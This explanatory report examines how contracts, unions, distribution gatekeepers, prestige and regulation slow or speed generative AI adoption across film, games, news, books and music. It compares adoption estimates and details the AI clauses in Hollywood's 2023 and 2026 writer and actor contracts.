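# Institutional inertia and the pace of generative AI uptake in media industries

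## What could slow a new technology in the media industries?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code from a prompt or an example. It reached a mass audience in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and companies in film, music, publishing and games have since adopted it at very uneven speeds. One explanation for slow adoption is institutional inertia, the tendency of existing rules, contracts and habits to keep an industry working in its old way after a new tool arrives. Other possible explanations are that the tools were not good enough or that audiences did not want what they produced.

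Uptake of generative AI can be sharply uneven even within one film production. Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, reported that Netflix's creative partners had used generative AI in about 300 titles by July of that year. Most of that work was in post-production, when editors, sound mixers and effects artists finish the picture, and it included crowd scenes, opening shots and historical battles. Little of this needs an actor's agreement. SAG-AFTRA, the US screen actors' union, summarised its contract for members in *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023). Under the contract, producers may alter a recorded performance without consent for purposes such as noise reduction, continuity or visual effects. But if they use the same software to generate a photorealistic shopkeeper in place of an actor they would otherwise have hired, they must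 notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. This duty doesn't apply to a generated animal character, even though one is no easier to make, because the clause covers only human roles.

Capability is what a system can do to a professional standard in a test, whether or not anyone uses it at work. Adoption is use in production. Its breadth is how many firms or titles use a tool, and its depth is how much of the work the tool does. Netflix's 300 titles are a measure of breadth. *The American Experiment*, a five-episode Netflix documentary with 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, illustrates depth. Ted Sarandos, the company's co-chief executive, said the makers had produced those minutes "twice as fast and at half the cost", which is a large saving on 17 minutes but a much smaller one across the series. Friction is a rule, contract, habit or cost that delays or redirects the use of a tool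 that already works. A rule against a tool that does not work is not friction, because it delays nothing.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing new methods from turning them into products, and both from adoption and wider spread. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. From this they predict that AI's large economic effects will take decades, though one can accept the distinction and still doubt the forecast.

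### Where a work needs permission

Friction arises where somebody has to say yes, and the four industries differ a good deal in how many such people there are.

A film producer raises money before there is anything to show, from a studio, a streaming service or distributors who buy territorial rights in advance, and then hires a large temporary workforce to write, shoot and finish the film. In Hollywood, the writers and actors work under union agreements. Buyers want to see the film's chain of title, the documents proving that the producer owns every right needed to sell it, and one image of doubtful origin can delay the sale. The producer therefore has to consider permissions during scripting, casting and post-production, and again at delivery.

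Music recordings are relatively cheap to make. Either a label pays the artist an advance and recovers it from royalties, or the artist covers the cost. A distributor then delivers the track to streaming services. A song and its recording carry separate rights, so anyone who borrows a melody, a sample or a singer's recognisable voice may need permission from several people. Someone who generates a wholly new track at home needs almost no one's permission until the distributor or streaming service reviews it.

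A book publisher usually pays the author an advance, edits and prints the book, and sells it through shops. The author normally promises in the contract that the work is original, and so bears much of the legal risk of machine-written text. Self-publishing authors work without a publisher and have to meet only the online shop's terms.

Large games take years to make, with funding from a publisher, a console maker or the studio's earlier sales. Employees make much of the art and code, and their work generally belongs to the employer, so a studio seldom needs an individual artist's permission to change its tools. But it does have to agree on terms with unionized voice and motion-capture performers, and with the online stores and console makers that sell the game.

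### Five frictions, and how each can run in reverse

Most of the friction comes from contracts, unions, distribution channels, prestige and regulation. They slow a technology through vetoes, added costs, delays, legal uncertainty or loss of reputation. Any of these sources of friction can also speed up adoption, usually by clarifying what a cautious firm may safely do.

Clients can slow a new technology most directly by forbidding it in their contracts. *AI & Emerging Technology Adoption in the Cultural and Creative Industries*, a study for the UK culture ministry by Vincent, Prince-Hodges and colleagues, drew on focus groups with 20 small creative firms in September 2025, then two panels of technology leaders and six case studies in January 2026. Some clients' contracts restricted or banned AI, while other clients asked for it to get faster delivery. Firms facing both often used AI only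 for work that no client sees. These firms had volunteered for a study of technology and were probably keener on it than average, which makes their caution more significant.

Long contracts can also help firms adopt a technology by assuring them of the income to pay for it. *Adoption of New Technology* (Hall and Khan, 2003), an economic survey, describes Susan Helper's 1995 study of American car-parts makers deciding whether to buy computer-controlled machine tools. Among firms that stood to gain a lot in efficiency but had no stable customers, fewer than half bought the machines. Firms with long contracts could count on the income to pay for them. Most media firms get their income project by project, so by this logic they would invest slowly even if no client objected.

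Unions seldom have a veto over a new tool, but they make it more expensive and slower to adopt. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* (May 2026), a studio that wants a synthetic performer (an AI-made character that looks human but resembles no particular person) in a role a union member could play must notify the union, bargain, and show that the character brings "significant additional value". If talks fail, the union can go to arbitration, and the damages may exceed what an actor would have earned. A producer cannot know that cost in advance, and for a two-line part, hiring an actor will often be cheaper.

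But the same kind of bargaining can also give companies a way to use the technology. ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) describes the terms on which advertisers may generate new performances from a digital replica, an AI-made likeness of a real performer, without the performer present. Advertisers must describe the intended use at least 48 hours ahead and obtain written consent. Because they know these requirements in advance, they can plan for them.

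Shops, streaming services, publishers and broadcasters are gatekeepers that decide what reaches the public. Netflix, for example, asks the companies that make its programmes to report any intended use of generative AI, although most low-risk uses are "unlikely to require legal review", according to the guidance quoted in TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*. StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production* lists the conditions for this lighter treatment, which include that the tool must not store or train on production data, the generated material must be temporary, and nobody may use it to replace performances or union-covered work without consent. A partner who cannot meet every condition may need written approval, and TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* adds that using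 generative AI for main characters, key visual elements or settings always requires it.

This effectively gives the buyer a veto. It also gives visual effects suppliers a list to check, so they don't have to guess what Netflix will accept. Netflix described its purpose as "enabling confident GenAI use", and invested in that goal in March 2026 by buying InterPositive, the actor Ben Affleck's film technology company, reportedly for up to $600 million.

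Prestige can slow adoption, through shame more than law. Film, literary publishing and parts of music are prestige economies, markets in which awards, reputation and peer approval bring work and money. The director Guillermo del Toro, who adapted *Frankenstein* for Netflix, said in October 2025 that he would "rather die" than use generative AI. Among less prominent workers and firms, Vincent and colleagues found staff opting out of AI features in software they already used, and firms that kept quiet about their use for fear of seeming to have lost their craft. These effects are hard to see in a budget. Reputation can also encourage adoption. Small firms in the study wanted examples from respected peers in their own field, and if a studio such as Aardman, the British animation company, uses a tool openly, the next firm to use it takes a smaller risk.

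Regulation adds compliance costs, and unsettled law leaves firms unsure who owns work made with AI or who might sue. Both weigh more on small firms, which spread legal fees over fewer projects. In *AI and the creative industries*, a London School of Economics report funded by Netflix, Davies, Siddique and colleagues (2025) classify 90% of creative firms as micro firms and note that 60% of EU firms regard regulation as a barrier to investment. The 60% figure covers all rules and all industries, so it is weak evidence about AI rules in media. The small firms that Vincent and colleagues interviewed asked for more guidance on intellectual property and data, because they expected it to make them readier to use the tools.

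### The shape of adoption over time

Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology across firms and uses. The number of users usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off as the market fills. Hall and Khan give two standard explanations for this pattern.

In one model, firms value the tool differently, and each adopts it once that value exceeds the cost. If valuations follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the cost at a given moment is c, the share of firms that have adopted is 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As the cost falls, the few enthusiasts adopt first, then the many firms in the middle, then the few sceptics.

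Adoption can also be gradual because firms learn from one another, even if they are otherwise identical. In a simple model, new adoption in each period is roughly βN(K − N), where N is the share of firms already using the tool, K is the share that ever will, and β is the speed at which word travels. New adoption is small when there are few users to learn from, and small again when few firms are left to adopt.

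Different frictions affect different terms in these formulas. An approval step raises c, so the same firms adopt, but later. A ban lowers K, the ceiling, and adoption cannot rise above that lower ceiling while the ban stands. A forecaster who mistakes one kind of friction for the other will badly misjudge the final level of adoption.

Uncertainty also gives firms a reason to delay, because they cannot recover the effort they spend learning a tool. It therefore makes sense to wait until the expected benefits exceed the costs by some margin. In 2024, a film company faced a union contract due to expire in June 2026, unsettled copyright law and tools that improved every few months. Waiting was reasonable, and "inertia" is a slightly unfair word for it. The argument applies less to a monthly software subscription than to a machine tool, since cancelling costs little, but a studio still cannot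 recover the time it spent retraining people and redesigning the work.

That redesign is also why the benefits of a new tool tend to come late. Davies and colleagues point out that industry had to reorganise before electricity showed its potential. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the employment evidence, gives the same explanation for why generative AI's effects look large in experiments but modest in labour surveys and official records. If an effects house can now finish a shot in half the time, but the client still reviews shots once a week and the producer fixed the budget a year ago, finishing early mostly leaves the artist waiting. The saving comes when somebody rewrites the schedule, bids for more shots and decides who checks the machine's output. The technology leaders on Vincent and colleagues' panels called this a "change project", and a ten-person firm has to do it in hours it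 could have billed.

Some of the gains from generative AI do not appear as savings. In a letter to shareholders quoted by IBC, the broadcasting trade organisation, Netflix said that certain productions would have left out key shots without the technology. A measure of cost alone would miss what those shots added for audiences.

### Three explanations for slow uptake

The explanations differ in what they lead one to expect.

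| | Institutions held it back | The tools were too weak | Audiences did not want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When use should rise | After a contract, ruling or shop policy settles the terms | After a better model arrives | As tastes change |
| Where use should be highest | Among people who need nobody's permission | Where mistakes are cheap to fix, whatever the rules | Where the audience cannot tell |
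| What would count against it | Low use among people free of all five frictions | Heavy, successful use by independents while unionised studios abstain | Equal sales with and without a disclosure label, a notice that AI was used |

Netflix uses generative AI heavily in post-production and little in human roles, which fits every explanation considered here. Replacing an actor triggers union duties, demands the most of the tool, and is the use viewers are most likely to notice and resent. The evidence from the British firms doesn't settle the question either, since they complained of client bans, errors that used up the time saved, and doubts about authenticity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on his essay with Kapoor, Narayanan stresses the gap between a model and a product, because a good evaluation score does not establish that anyone can use the model at work.

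The explanations can also hold together, or feed one another. A studio gives up little by accepting limits on software that cannot yet do the job, so a strict clause signed in 2023 may record weak tools as much as strong unions. By 2026 the same clause could bind for the first time. Sorting this out depends on the order of events, and film has the clearest public record:

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
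- **13 July 2023:** SAG-AFTRA issues its strike order.
- **9 November 2023:** The union suspends the strike, and the new actors' contract takes effect.
- **March 2026:** Netflix buys InterPositive.
- **2 May 2026:** The union and the major studios reach a tentative deal on the next contract, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), a notice from the alliance that bargains for the studios and streamers.
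- **4 June 2026:** Members approve it, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026).
- **1 July 2026:** The contract begins a four-year term, the dates of which appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).
- **16 July 2026:** Netflix reports generative AI in about 300 of the year's titles.

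## How much do media companies use generative AI?

Recent estimates of how many media producers use generative AI run from about one in five to almost nine in ten. Some of this range reflects real differences between sectors, since the tools are more useful in visual effects than in live classical music, but much of it comes from differences in what each organisation counted. Netflix counts titles in which someone used a tool, survey organisers count people or firms who say they use one, and researchers with text detectors count articles that contain machine-written passages. These figures all measure how widely the tools are used. Figures for how heavily producers use them are scarcer, and most describe single projects.

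Depth of use limits how much an industry can gain. Its costs fall by roughly the share of productions that use the tool, times the share of the work the tool does in each, times the saving on that work. If every producer used a tool that halved the cost of 2% of the work, breadth would be 100% but total costs would fall by 1%.

### Film and television

Netflix's count of roughly 300 titles includes any that used "GenAI workflows", a phrase from its July 2026 shareholder letter, which is quoted in Engadget's *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year* (2026). Engadget reports that a year earlier, Netflix had used the technology in at least one original show. That show was *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science fiction series, and Netflix disclosed using the technology in a single sequence.

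Netflix's use of generative AI surely grew in those twelve months, but not three-hundredfold, because the two figures count different things. The sequence in *The Eternaut* was finished footage that viewers saw. According to IBC (2026), the 300 titles used generative AI for work ranging from early concepts and pre-visualisation (rough versions of a scene, made to plan the shoot) to post-production and release. A series may therefore count because a designer generated a few sketches for internal use, and *The American Experiment* also counts as only one title. Calculating a percentage would require knowing how many titles Netflix and its partners worked on in the same months.

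Netflix also had a reason to count its AI use generously. Gerut reports that the company's revenue growth slowed from 16% to 13% between the first and second quarters, and that its shares fell by as much as 9% after the results. Investors worried about slowing growth want to hear about efficiency. Visual effects artists whose colleagues despise the tools have a reason to underreport using them, so company counts are probably too high and workers' own reports too low.

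Sarandos said that AI halved the time and cost of making 17 minutes of *The American Experiment* compared with "previous options". But he also said that the series could not feasibly have had the same scope before, so the saving may be on footage that Netflix would never have bought without AI. Netflix's total spending won't show whether AI saved it money either. The company expects its content budget, $17.1 billion in 2025, to rise by 10%, or about $1.7 billion, in 2026, and Sarandos said that savings would probably go into more programmes. If AI halved the cost of 2% of the work, Netflix would save less than $200 million, which would be hard to detect within that rise.

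British studios give better figures for how deeply they use AI, though for narrower tools. *AI Adoption Plan*, by Sally Davies (2026), the UK's AI champion for the creative industries, describes how Aardman uses a tool called Copycat to find and repair faulty frames so that animators don't have to reshoot them. Copycat now does 70 to 80% of that work. Framestore, a visual effects company, applies similar software to repetitive jobs such as rotoscoping, which means tracing a figure frame by frame to separate it from the background. Framestore says that its early projects broke even within two months and that those in full use have each produced "seven-figure" value (Davies 2026).

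Davies classes both as "directed AI", meaning machine learning that solves one predictable problem. He treats generative AI separately, and only specialist teams at Aardman are exploring it. Directed tools can do most of a job because the studio has defined it tightly. Many animation firms use generative tools for early concepts but keep the results out of the work they hand to clients. Davies compares AI use in British film and television to an iceberg, with most of it behind the scenes or experimental.

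### Games

The Game Developers Conference surveyed more than 2,300 people in the games industry for its annual survey, *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). Of these, 36% used generative AI tools in their job, while 52% said that their company or department used them. Among those who didn't use the tools themselves, 35% had colleagues who did.

Use of the tools also differed between the people who make games and the people who sell and manage them. At game studios, 30% used the tools, compared with 58% at publishers, support firms and marketing agencies. Upper management used them more (47%) than ordinary staff (29%).

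GDC then asked the respondents who use generative AI what they use it for. Research and brainstorming was the most common use, at 81%, followed by office tasks such as email (47%) and help with code (47%). Only 19% generated game assets such as images, models and sounds, and only 5% used AI in features that players interact with directly. Since 36% of all respondents use the tools, about 7% of the whole sample generated assets and about 2% used AI in player-facing features. These figures don't fully measure how much people use the tools, because a respondent who generated one texture in a year could tick the same box as someone who generated hundreds.

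Respondents dislike generative AI most when it comes closest to their own craft. In GDC's survey, 64% of visual and technical artists thought it was having a negative effect on the industry, as did 63% of designers and writers and 59% of programmers. Across the whole sample the figure was 52%, up from 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. GDC warns against comparing years because it rewrote the survey and recruited more marketers, executives and investors. But executives and business staff were the most likely to call the effect positive, so recruiting more of them should have lowered the negative share, and the rise is probably real.

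Outlook Respawn's *Generative AI Use Among Game Developers Falls to 29% in 2026* (2026) reports survey figures from the Game Developer Collective and the research firm Omdia that put use at 29% in early 2026, down from 36% a year earlier. The newer figure is almost identical to the 30% GDC's survey found among people at studios, so the two surveys agree once publishers and marketers are left out. The apparent drop may mean that developers gave up the tools, or that they became less willing to admit to using them. One game designer in California wrote in GDC's survey, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash."

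GDC's three-point margin of error covers only chance variation in who answered. It doesn't account for the makeup of the sample, in which 54% of respondents lived in the United States and more than half had attended the conference at least once. The list of tools was also already out of date. GDC had left out Claude Code, which writes and edits software, and several respondents added it by hand. The results came out in January 2026, so they don't cover the stronger coding tools released later that year.

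To remaster its 1996 adventure game *Broken Sword* for modern screen resolutions, the British studio Revolution Software trained a neural network on its old character drawings, including several thousand of the main character alone. According to Davies, the network failed on heads and hands, so the developers used it where it worked and finished the frames by hand. Davies presents this as a good example of AI supporting skilled people, but in *Dream Machine*, a book on AI in creative work, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) quote the studio's co-founder, Charles Cecil, as saying that AI "was an expensive mistake".

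### News

Newspapers seldom tell readers when they have used AI, so researchers have used text detectors to measure it. These programs, trained on human and machine writing, estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a given passage. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a commercial detector called Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mix of human and AI writing.

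The reliability of such a number depends on the detector's two error rates. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of AI text and wrongly flags a share *f* of human text. If the true share of AI articles is *p*, the detector will flag a share *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all articles, so *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). False alarms distort the estimate most where AI use is rare. Russell and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, that result would be consistent with no AI use at all.

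Pangram's false positive rate is much lower than that. It flagged only five (0.1%) of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released. At that rate, the formula leaves both figures nearly unchanged. If the detector also misses a tenth of AI articles, the true overall share rises to about 10%. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, which is a reason for caution, but they also checked 1,000 articles with a competing detector, GPTZero. It agreed on 98% of the articles Pangram had labeled human and 78% of those Pangram had labeled AI-generated. If the same held for every flagged article, both detectors would flag about 7% of all articles.

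Use was very uneven. Newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 had 9.3% of their articles flagged, more than five times the rate at larger papers. Some newspaper chains exceeded 15% while others stayed under 1%, and at one owner, Advance Publications, 81% of weather reports contained AI text. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) summarises a separate study that ran several detectors on over 40,000 news articles and also found the heaviest use at local and college outlets. Large papers may use less AI because their editors are stricter, but small papers also have fewer reporters to fill the same space, and circulation figures don't show how much each factor matters.

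At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces for AI use in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Occasional guests wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces, and politicians, executives and scientists used AI the most. The rate for the papers' veteran columnists was under 0.5%. Guests and staff had access to the same chatbots, but guests don't work under newsroom rules or depend on a journalist's reputation. This is some evidence that newsroom rules and concern for reputation hold staff back, though it is imperfect, since a senator who once had an aide draft an article may now use AI instead.

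Surveys of journalists show much wider use of AI than detectors do. Russell and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Damian Radcliffe in which over half of journalists used AI to edit their work and about a third used it to generate text. In their own sample, a detector found AI content from only 1,453 of 34,608 writers (4%). Light editing can explain at least part of the gap, because it leaves little for a detector to find. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier models need only one text* that Pangram reports AI assistance only once the editing has passed a certain threshold. A reporter who has a chatbot fix commas in every story would therefore count as a daily user in a survey but go undetected by Pangram.

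Detectors have improved a good deal. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the current version of Pangram caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English. It also flagged 188 of 1,000 news articles from November 2026, or 19%. That is double the newspaper rate of summer 2025, and some of the difference is very probably real growth. However, the researchers chose the articles to test detectors on recent text, not to represent newspapers as a whole, and they used a newer version of Pangram with a different cut-off than the 2025 count, so the 19% indicates the direction of change more than the level of use.

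Measurements from elsewhere are weaker. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), a study of Turkish news, trained a classifier to recognise articles that ChatGPT had rewritten and applied it to 300 random items from each year from 2023 to 2026. It flagged about 2.5% on average, with no upward trend. Turkish newsrooms may have hardly changed, but a classifier that wrongly flags one or two in every hundred human-written articles would produce a similar result.

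Quality is another reason to separate writing from editing. Russell and colleagues found at least one invented or wrong claim in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated, and in 5 of 100 that it had classified as human-written. These errors were published, so editors had either missed them or not reviewed the articles.

Machine writing has spread faster outside newspapers. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor of company announcements, contained AI text in June 2026, about twice the share a year earlier. Aerts wrote it for Pangram, which sells the detector used to identify the AI text. This text can also reach the news through reporters who write their own articles, since they may quote a statement that a company's chatbot wrote.

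Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of all web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They applied an elaborate form of the correction above, with separate error rates for different languages, kinds of site and text lengths, and measured the detectors' false alarm rates on pages from before 2022. The share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year, which puts it near 16% in the summer of 2025, when the figure for American newspapers was 9%. The gap in new writing was wider, because the web figure includes old pages and the newspaper figure covers only new articles. The share was 11.6% among the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% among the least linked, a pattern similar to that of large and small newspapers.

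### Books and music

AI use is harder to measure among writers and musicians, partly because many work alone and partly because admitting to it can cost them money. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, reports that people have credited the detector Pangram with helping to sink a lucrative book deal. Authors under contract therefore have a strong reason to answer "no" in surveys, even if they use AI.

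The highest figures come from broad surveys of creative workers. Adobe, which sells image and video software, reported in 2025 that 86% of 16,000 creators in eight countries used generative AI (cited in Woodbridge and O'Hare). *The Art in Artificial Intelligence*, a Canadian study by Vu and Laghaei (2026), describes Adobe's respondents as young digital content creators, who often used the tools for minor edits, alterations and enlarging images. It also cites a survey in which almost 49% of creative professionals used generative AI daily and another 34% occasionally. Neither survey's results separate novelists from illustrators. Adobe's figure probably overstates use in traditional publishing and music, since people who make online content for a living depend on software much more than poets or cellists do.

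Canada's official industry categories are too broad to show much about AI use in media. Vu and Laghaei report that in 2024 firms in information and culture had the second-highest rate of AI adoption of any sector in the country, while arts, entertainment and recreation had one of the lowest. Under the industrial classification that Canada shares with the United States, the first sector combines book publishers and record labels with software and telecoms companies, and the second combines independent authors and performers with gyms and casinos. A novel's publisher is therefore counted in a high-adoption sector and its author in a low-adoption one, and neither rate is a good measure of AI use in books.

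Vu and Laghaei also compared actual use of AI tools with how much harm an error would do in each kind of task. Use in creative work was concentrated in tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as editing, making graphics and drafting. This pattern would be expected if unreliable tools were the main obstacle to uptake, but workers also rarely need anyone's consent for those tasks.

### Official business figures

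Davies gives the broadest British figures. In 2026, 51% of creative businesses reported using AI, compared with 33% of all businesses. IT, software and computer services, which Britain counts among the creative industries, raise the average, with 60% using AI. The figure was 53% in design and fashion, 44% in film, television, video and photography, and 22% in music, performing and visual arts.

These businesses reported using AI of any kind, which is a broader measure than generative AI use, and most firms begin with office work such as forecasting costs, setting prices and summarising information. A television company that uses a chatbot only for its budgets counts as an adopter on this measure. Each firm probably counts once, so a two-person video company may carry as much weight as a studio with thousands of staff.

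In the same document, Davies puts adoption at 44% among enterprises with 250 or more employees and about 24% among micro-businesses, which are about 18 months behind. These figures cannot be a breakdown of the headline 51%. About nine in ten creative firms are micro-businesses, so if 24% of those used AI, the total would reach only about 32% even if every larger firm used it. The size figures must therefore come from a different set of firms or a different question.

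### The figures side by side

Dates refer to the period measured where the source gives one, and otherwise to publication.

| Industry | Measure | Date | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and television | Netflix titles with any generative AI "workflow" (Engadget) | January–July 2026 | About 300 titles | 17 minutes of one five-episode series (Gerut) |
| Film, television, video and photography, UK | Firms using any AI (Davies) | June 2026 | 44% | 70–80% of one frame-repair process at Aardman, with directed AI |
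| Games | Workers using generative AI in their job (GDC) | January 2026 | 36%; 30% at studios | About 7% of all respondents generate assets, and 2% work on player-facing features |
| Newspapers, US | Articles that a detector flagged (Russell and colleagues) | June–September 2025 | 9.1% | 5.2% AI-generated, 3.9% mixed |
| News articles, test sample | Articles that a detector flagged (Desai and colleagues) | November 2026 | 19% | Not separated |
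| Press releases, US | Releases containing AI text (Aerts) | June 2026 | 48% | Not separated |
| Music, performing and visual arts, UK | Firms using any AI (Davies) | June 2026 | 22% | Not measured |
| Digital creators, eight countries | People using generative AI, from Adobe's survey (Woodbridge and O'Hare) | 2025 | 86% | Often minor edits and enlarging images (Vu and Laghaei) |

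## What do Hollywood's union contracts allow?

Netflix and its partners use generative AI mostly in planning and post-production, while the unions' most detailed AI rules concern writing and acting. A collective bargaining agreement is a contract between a union and employers that sets minimum terms for everyone it covers. The AMPTP, the studios' bargaining alliance, signs a separate agreement with each craft's union. Several agreements therefore govern one film set, and a studio may use AI wherever none of them prohibits it.

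In 2026 the writers, actors and directors each agreed to four-year contracts instead of the three-year term that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as usual. The studios' top priority in all the talks was a longer period without strikes, according to *No more strikes?* (2026) in the film technology outlet RedShark News. Crews and animators signed their contracts in 2024, so they will negotiate again much sooner.

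| Workers | Union | Contract with the studios |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Writers Guild of America (WGA) | 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030 |
| Actors | SAG-AFTRA | 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030 |
| Directors and their teams | Directors Guild of America (DGA) | 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030 |
| Film and television crews | IATSE | 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2027 |
| Animators | The Animation Guild, part of IATSE | 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2027 |

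### What the 2023 strikes won

Writers struck from May to September 2023 and actors from July to November, with AI a main issue in both disputes. Under the writers' contract, software is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for a writer's work. WGA's *Know Your Rights*, a guide for members, explains that if a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires someone to fix it, the studio cannot pay the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats that person as the script's first writer.

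An AI-generated draft doesn't count as source material when writing credits are decided. Credits determine who receives residuals, the payments writers get as a programme stays in circulation, which can exceed the original fee. According to the WGA's summary of the 2026 contract, three years of residuals on a one-hour programme for the largest streaming services come to $89,370. The minimum fee for writing a one-hour network episode was $46,759 just before that contract took effect. If studios could credit AI with part of the story, they might save on both fees and residuals.

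A studio must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material, and it cannot make them use AI software. Writers also agreed to use AI only if the company consents and they follow its policies. These rules don't stop an executive from generating a hundred outlines and choosing one. They remove most of what a studio could save on the writer's fee, but the studio can still save on work that executives used to pay others to do before a writer joined.

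Some clauses that aren't about AI also protect writers' jobs. On many series, studios must employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, and they can't use software to fill those positions, however good it becomes. From January 2027, this requirement will cover more streaming and pay-television programmes.

The actors' 2023 contract dealt mainly with digital replicas of real performers. SAG-AFTRA's bulletin *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) distinguishes an "employment-based" replica, which a producer creates in connection with an actor's job on a film, from an "independently created" one. For example, an actor might already own a replica and license it to a producer who has never employed that actor on set. According to Truthdig's *SAG-AFTRA's New Contract Falls Short on AI*, producers must give 48 hours' notice, get "clear and conspicuous" consent and pay the actor for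 an employment-based replica. Consent often remains valid after the actor's death unless the actor has limited it, which matters more for famous actors than for most members.

### Writers get notice of AI training, but no price

The writers kept all their 2023 rules in 2026. The main addition concerns training, in which a developer feeds existing works to an AI model so that it learns to produce similar ones. Under the contract text published by the WGA (2026), a company must notify the guild in writing when it licenses scripts for training. This rule applies only if an outside company pays the studio for the licence, and the system is commercially available to the public and learns from the scripts to create new outputs.

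Under those conditions, a studio would owe the guild no notice if it trained a private model on its own scripts or licensed scripts to a subsidiary. The exception for affiliates matters in practice because Netflix now owns a film technology company, InterPositive. The guild can still ask about such projects at the AI meetings that each company must hold at least twice a year on request, subject to confidentiality agreements. It has also reserved its right to argue that training on members' scripts breaches the contract or the law.

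When a licence meets the conditions, the guild may ask to discuss it, "including remuneration, if any", but the company doesn't have to pay writers anything. RedShark News considers these safeguards notably weaker than the actors' and suggests that writers traded AI enforcement for $321 million for their health plan. According to the WGA's breakdown, only $280 million of that is new company contributions, and most of the rest is money diverted from the parental leave fund. A trade is plausible, since the guild described the health fund as a key focus of the talks, but outsiders can't know what the studios would have paid for training rights.

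### Actors get tighter control of their replicas

The 2026 changes to the actors' contract mostly close gaps in the 2023 consent rules. Producers can now build a convincing replica of an actor from a film's footage, without a scan, and the Association of Talent Agents reports that the new contract explicitly gives such replicas the same protection as scanned ones. Producers also need a business reason they can state before they ask an actor to consent to a scan, but they don't have to volunteer it, so an actor who doesn't ask may never hear it.

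Producers may also use a replica to alter a performance without fresh consent if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Under the old wording, a producer who rewrote the dialogue in June for a scene filmed in March could have argued that the new lines matched the script. Now only a script that the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene counts.

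The 2023 contract required producers to obtain consent and contribute to the benefit funds for independently created replicas, but left pay open to negotiation, which favours better-known actors. From 2026, producers must pay at least the union's day rate, plus residuals wherever an actor performing in person would earn them. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for the actor's protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same duties in writing. Film companies often change hands, and without this clause a replica could end up with an owner that had never signed the contract.

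The ban on replicas during strikes protects the union's bargaining power more than any individual's income. An actor's threat to stop work has little force if a studio can carry on with the actor's likeness. During a strike, producers therefore may not use a replica if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work. Alterations that need no consent still seem to be allowed, so a studio could finish scenes it had already shot. The ban will probably matter most in the summer of 2030, when the contract expires, because the union cannot call a strike over AI before then, according to RedShark News.

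Dubbing is the clearest case of a contract taking away something studios were free to do. Under the 2023 terms, a producer could use a replica to render an actor's performance in another language without asking the actor. The new contract requires consent for pictures that begin principal photography, the main period of filming, on or after 1 July 2027. A film that starts shooting in June 2027 stays under the old rule even if it reaches cinemas in 2029. Comparing films that start shooting just before and just after the deadline would help test whether contracts slow adoption. If AI dubbing is markedly rarer in the later group, the software is unlikely to be the cause, because it will be the same for both.

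### Synthetic performers and the "Tilly tax"

According to the talent agents, the clause on synthetic performers, which resemble no particular person, applies only if the producer has hired no actor for the role and no human supplies the voice. A producer who generated a character's body but hired an actor to voice it would therefore seem to fall outside the clause, although the union might well challenge that reading.

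Going into the talks, SAG-AFTRA was expected to ask for a much simpler rule, under which a production that used a synthetic performer would pay a union member's wage for the role into a compensation fund. Industry people called this the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress whose appearance caused a stir in Hollywood in 2025. The payment would have removed the main financial reason to use a synthetic performer, because the producer would owe the actor's wage either way.

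The studios refused. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the proposal was a nonstarter because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, and studios have long resisted contract terms for technology without an established record of use. That resistance contributed to the 2023 deadlock over AI. The studios may also have had another motive, since a studio that expects synthetic performers to become much cheaper than actors has good reason not to fix their price at an actor's wage. But the stated reason is also sensible, because neither side could know which uses it was pricing.

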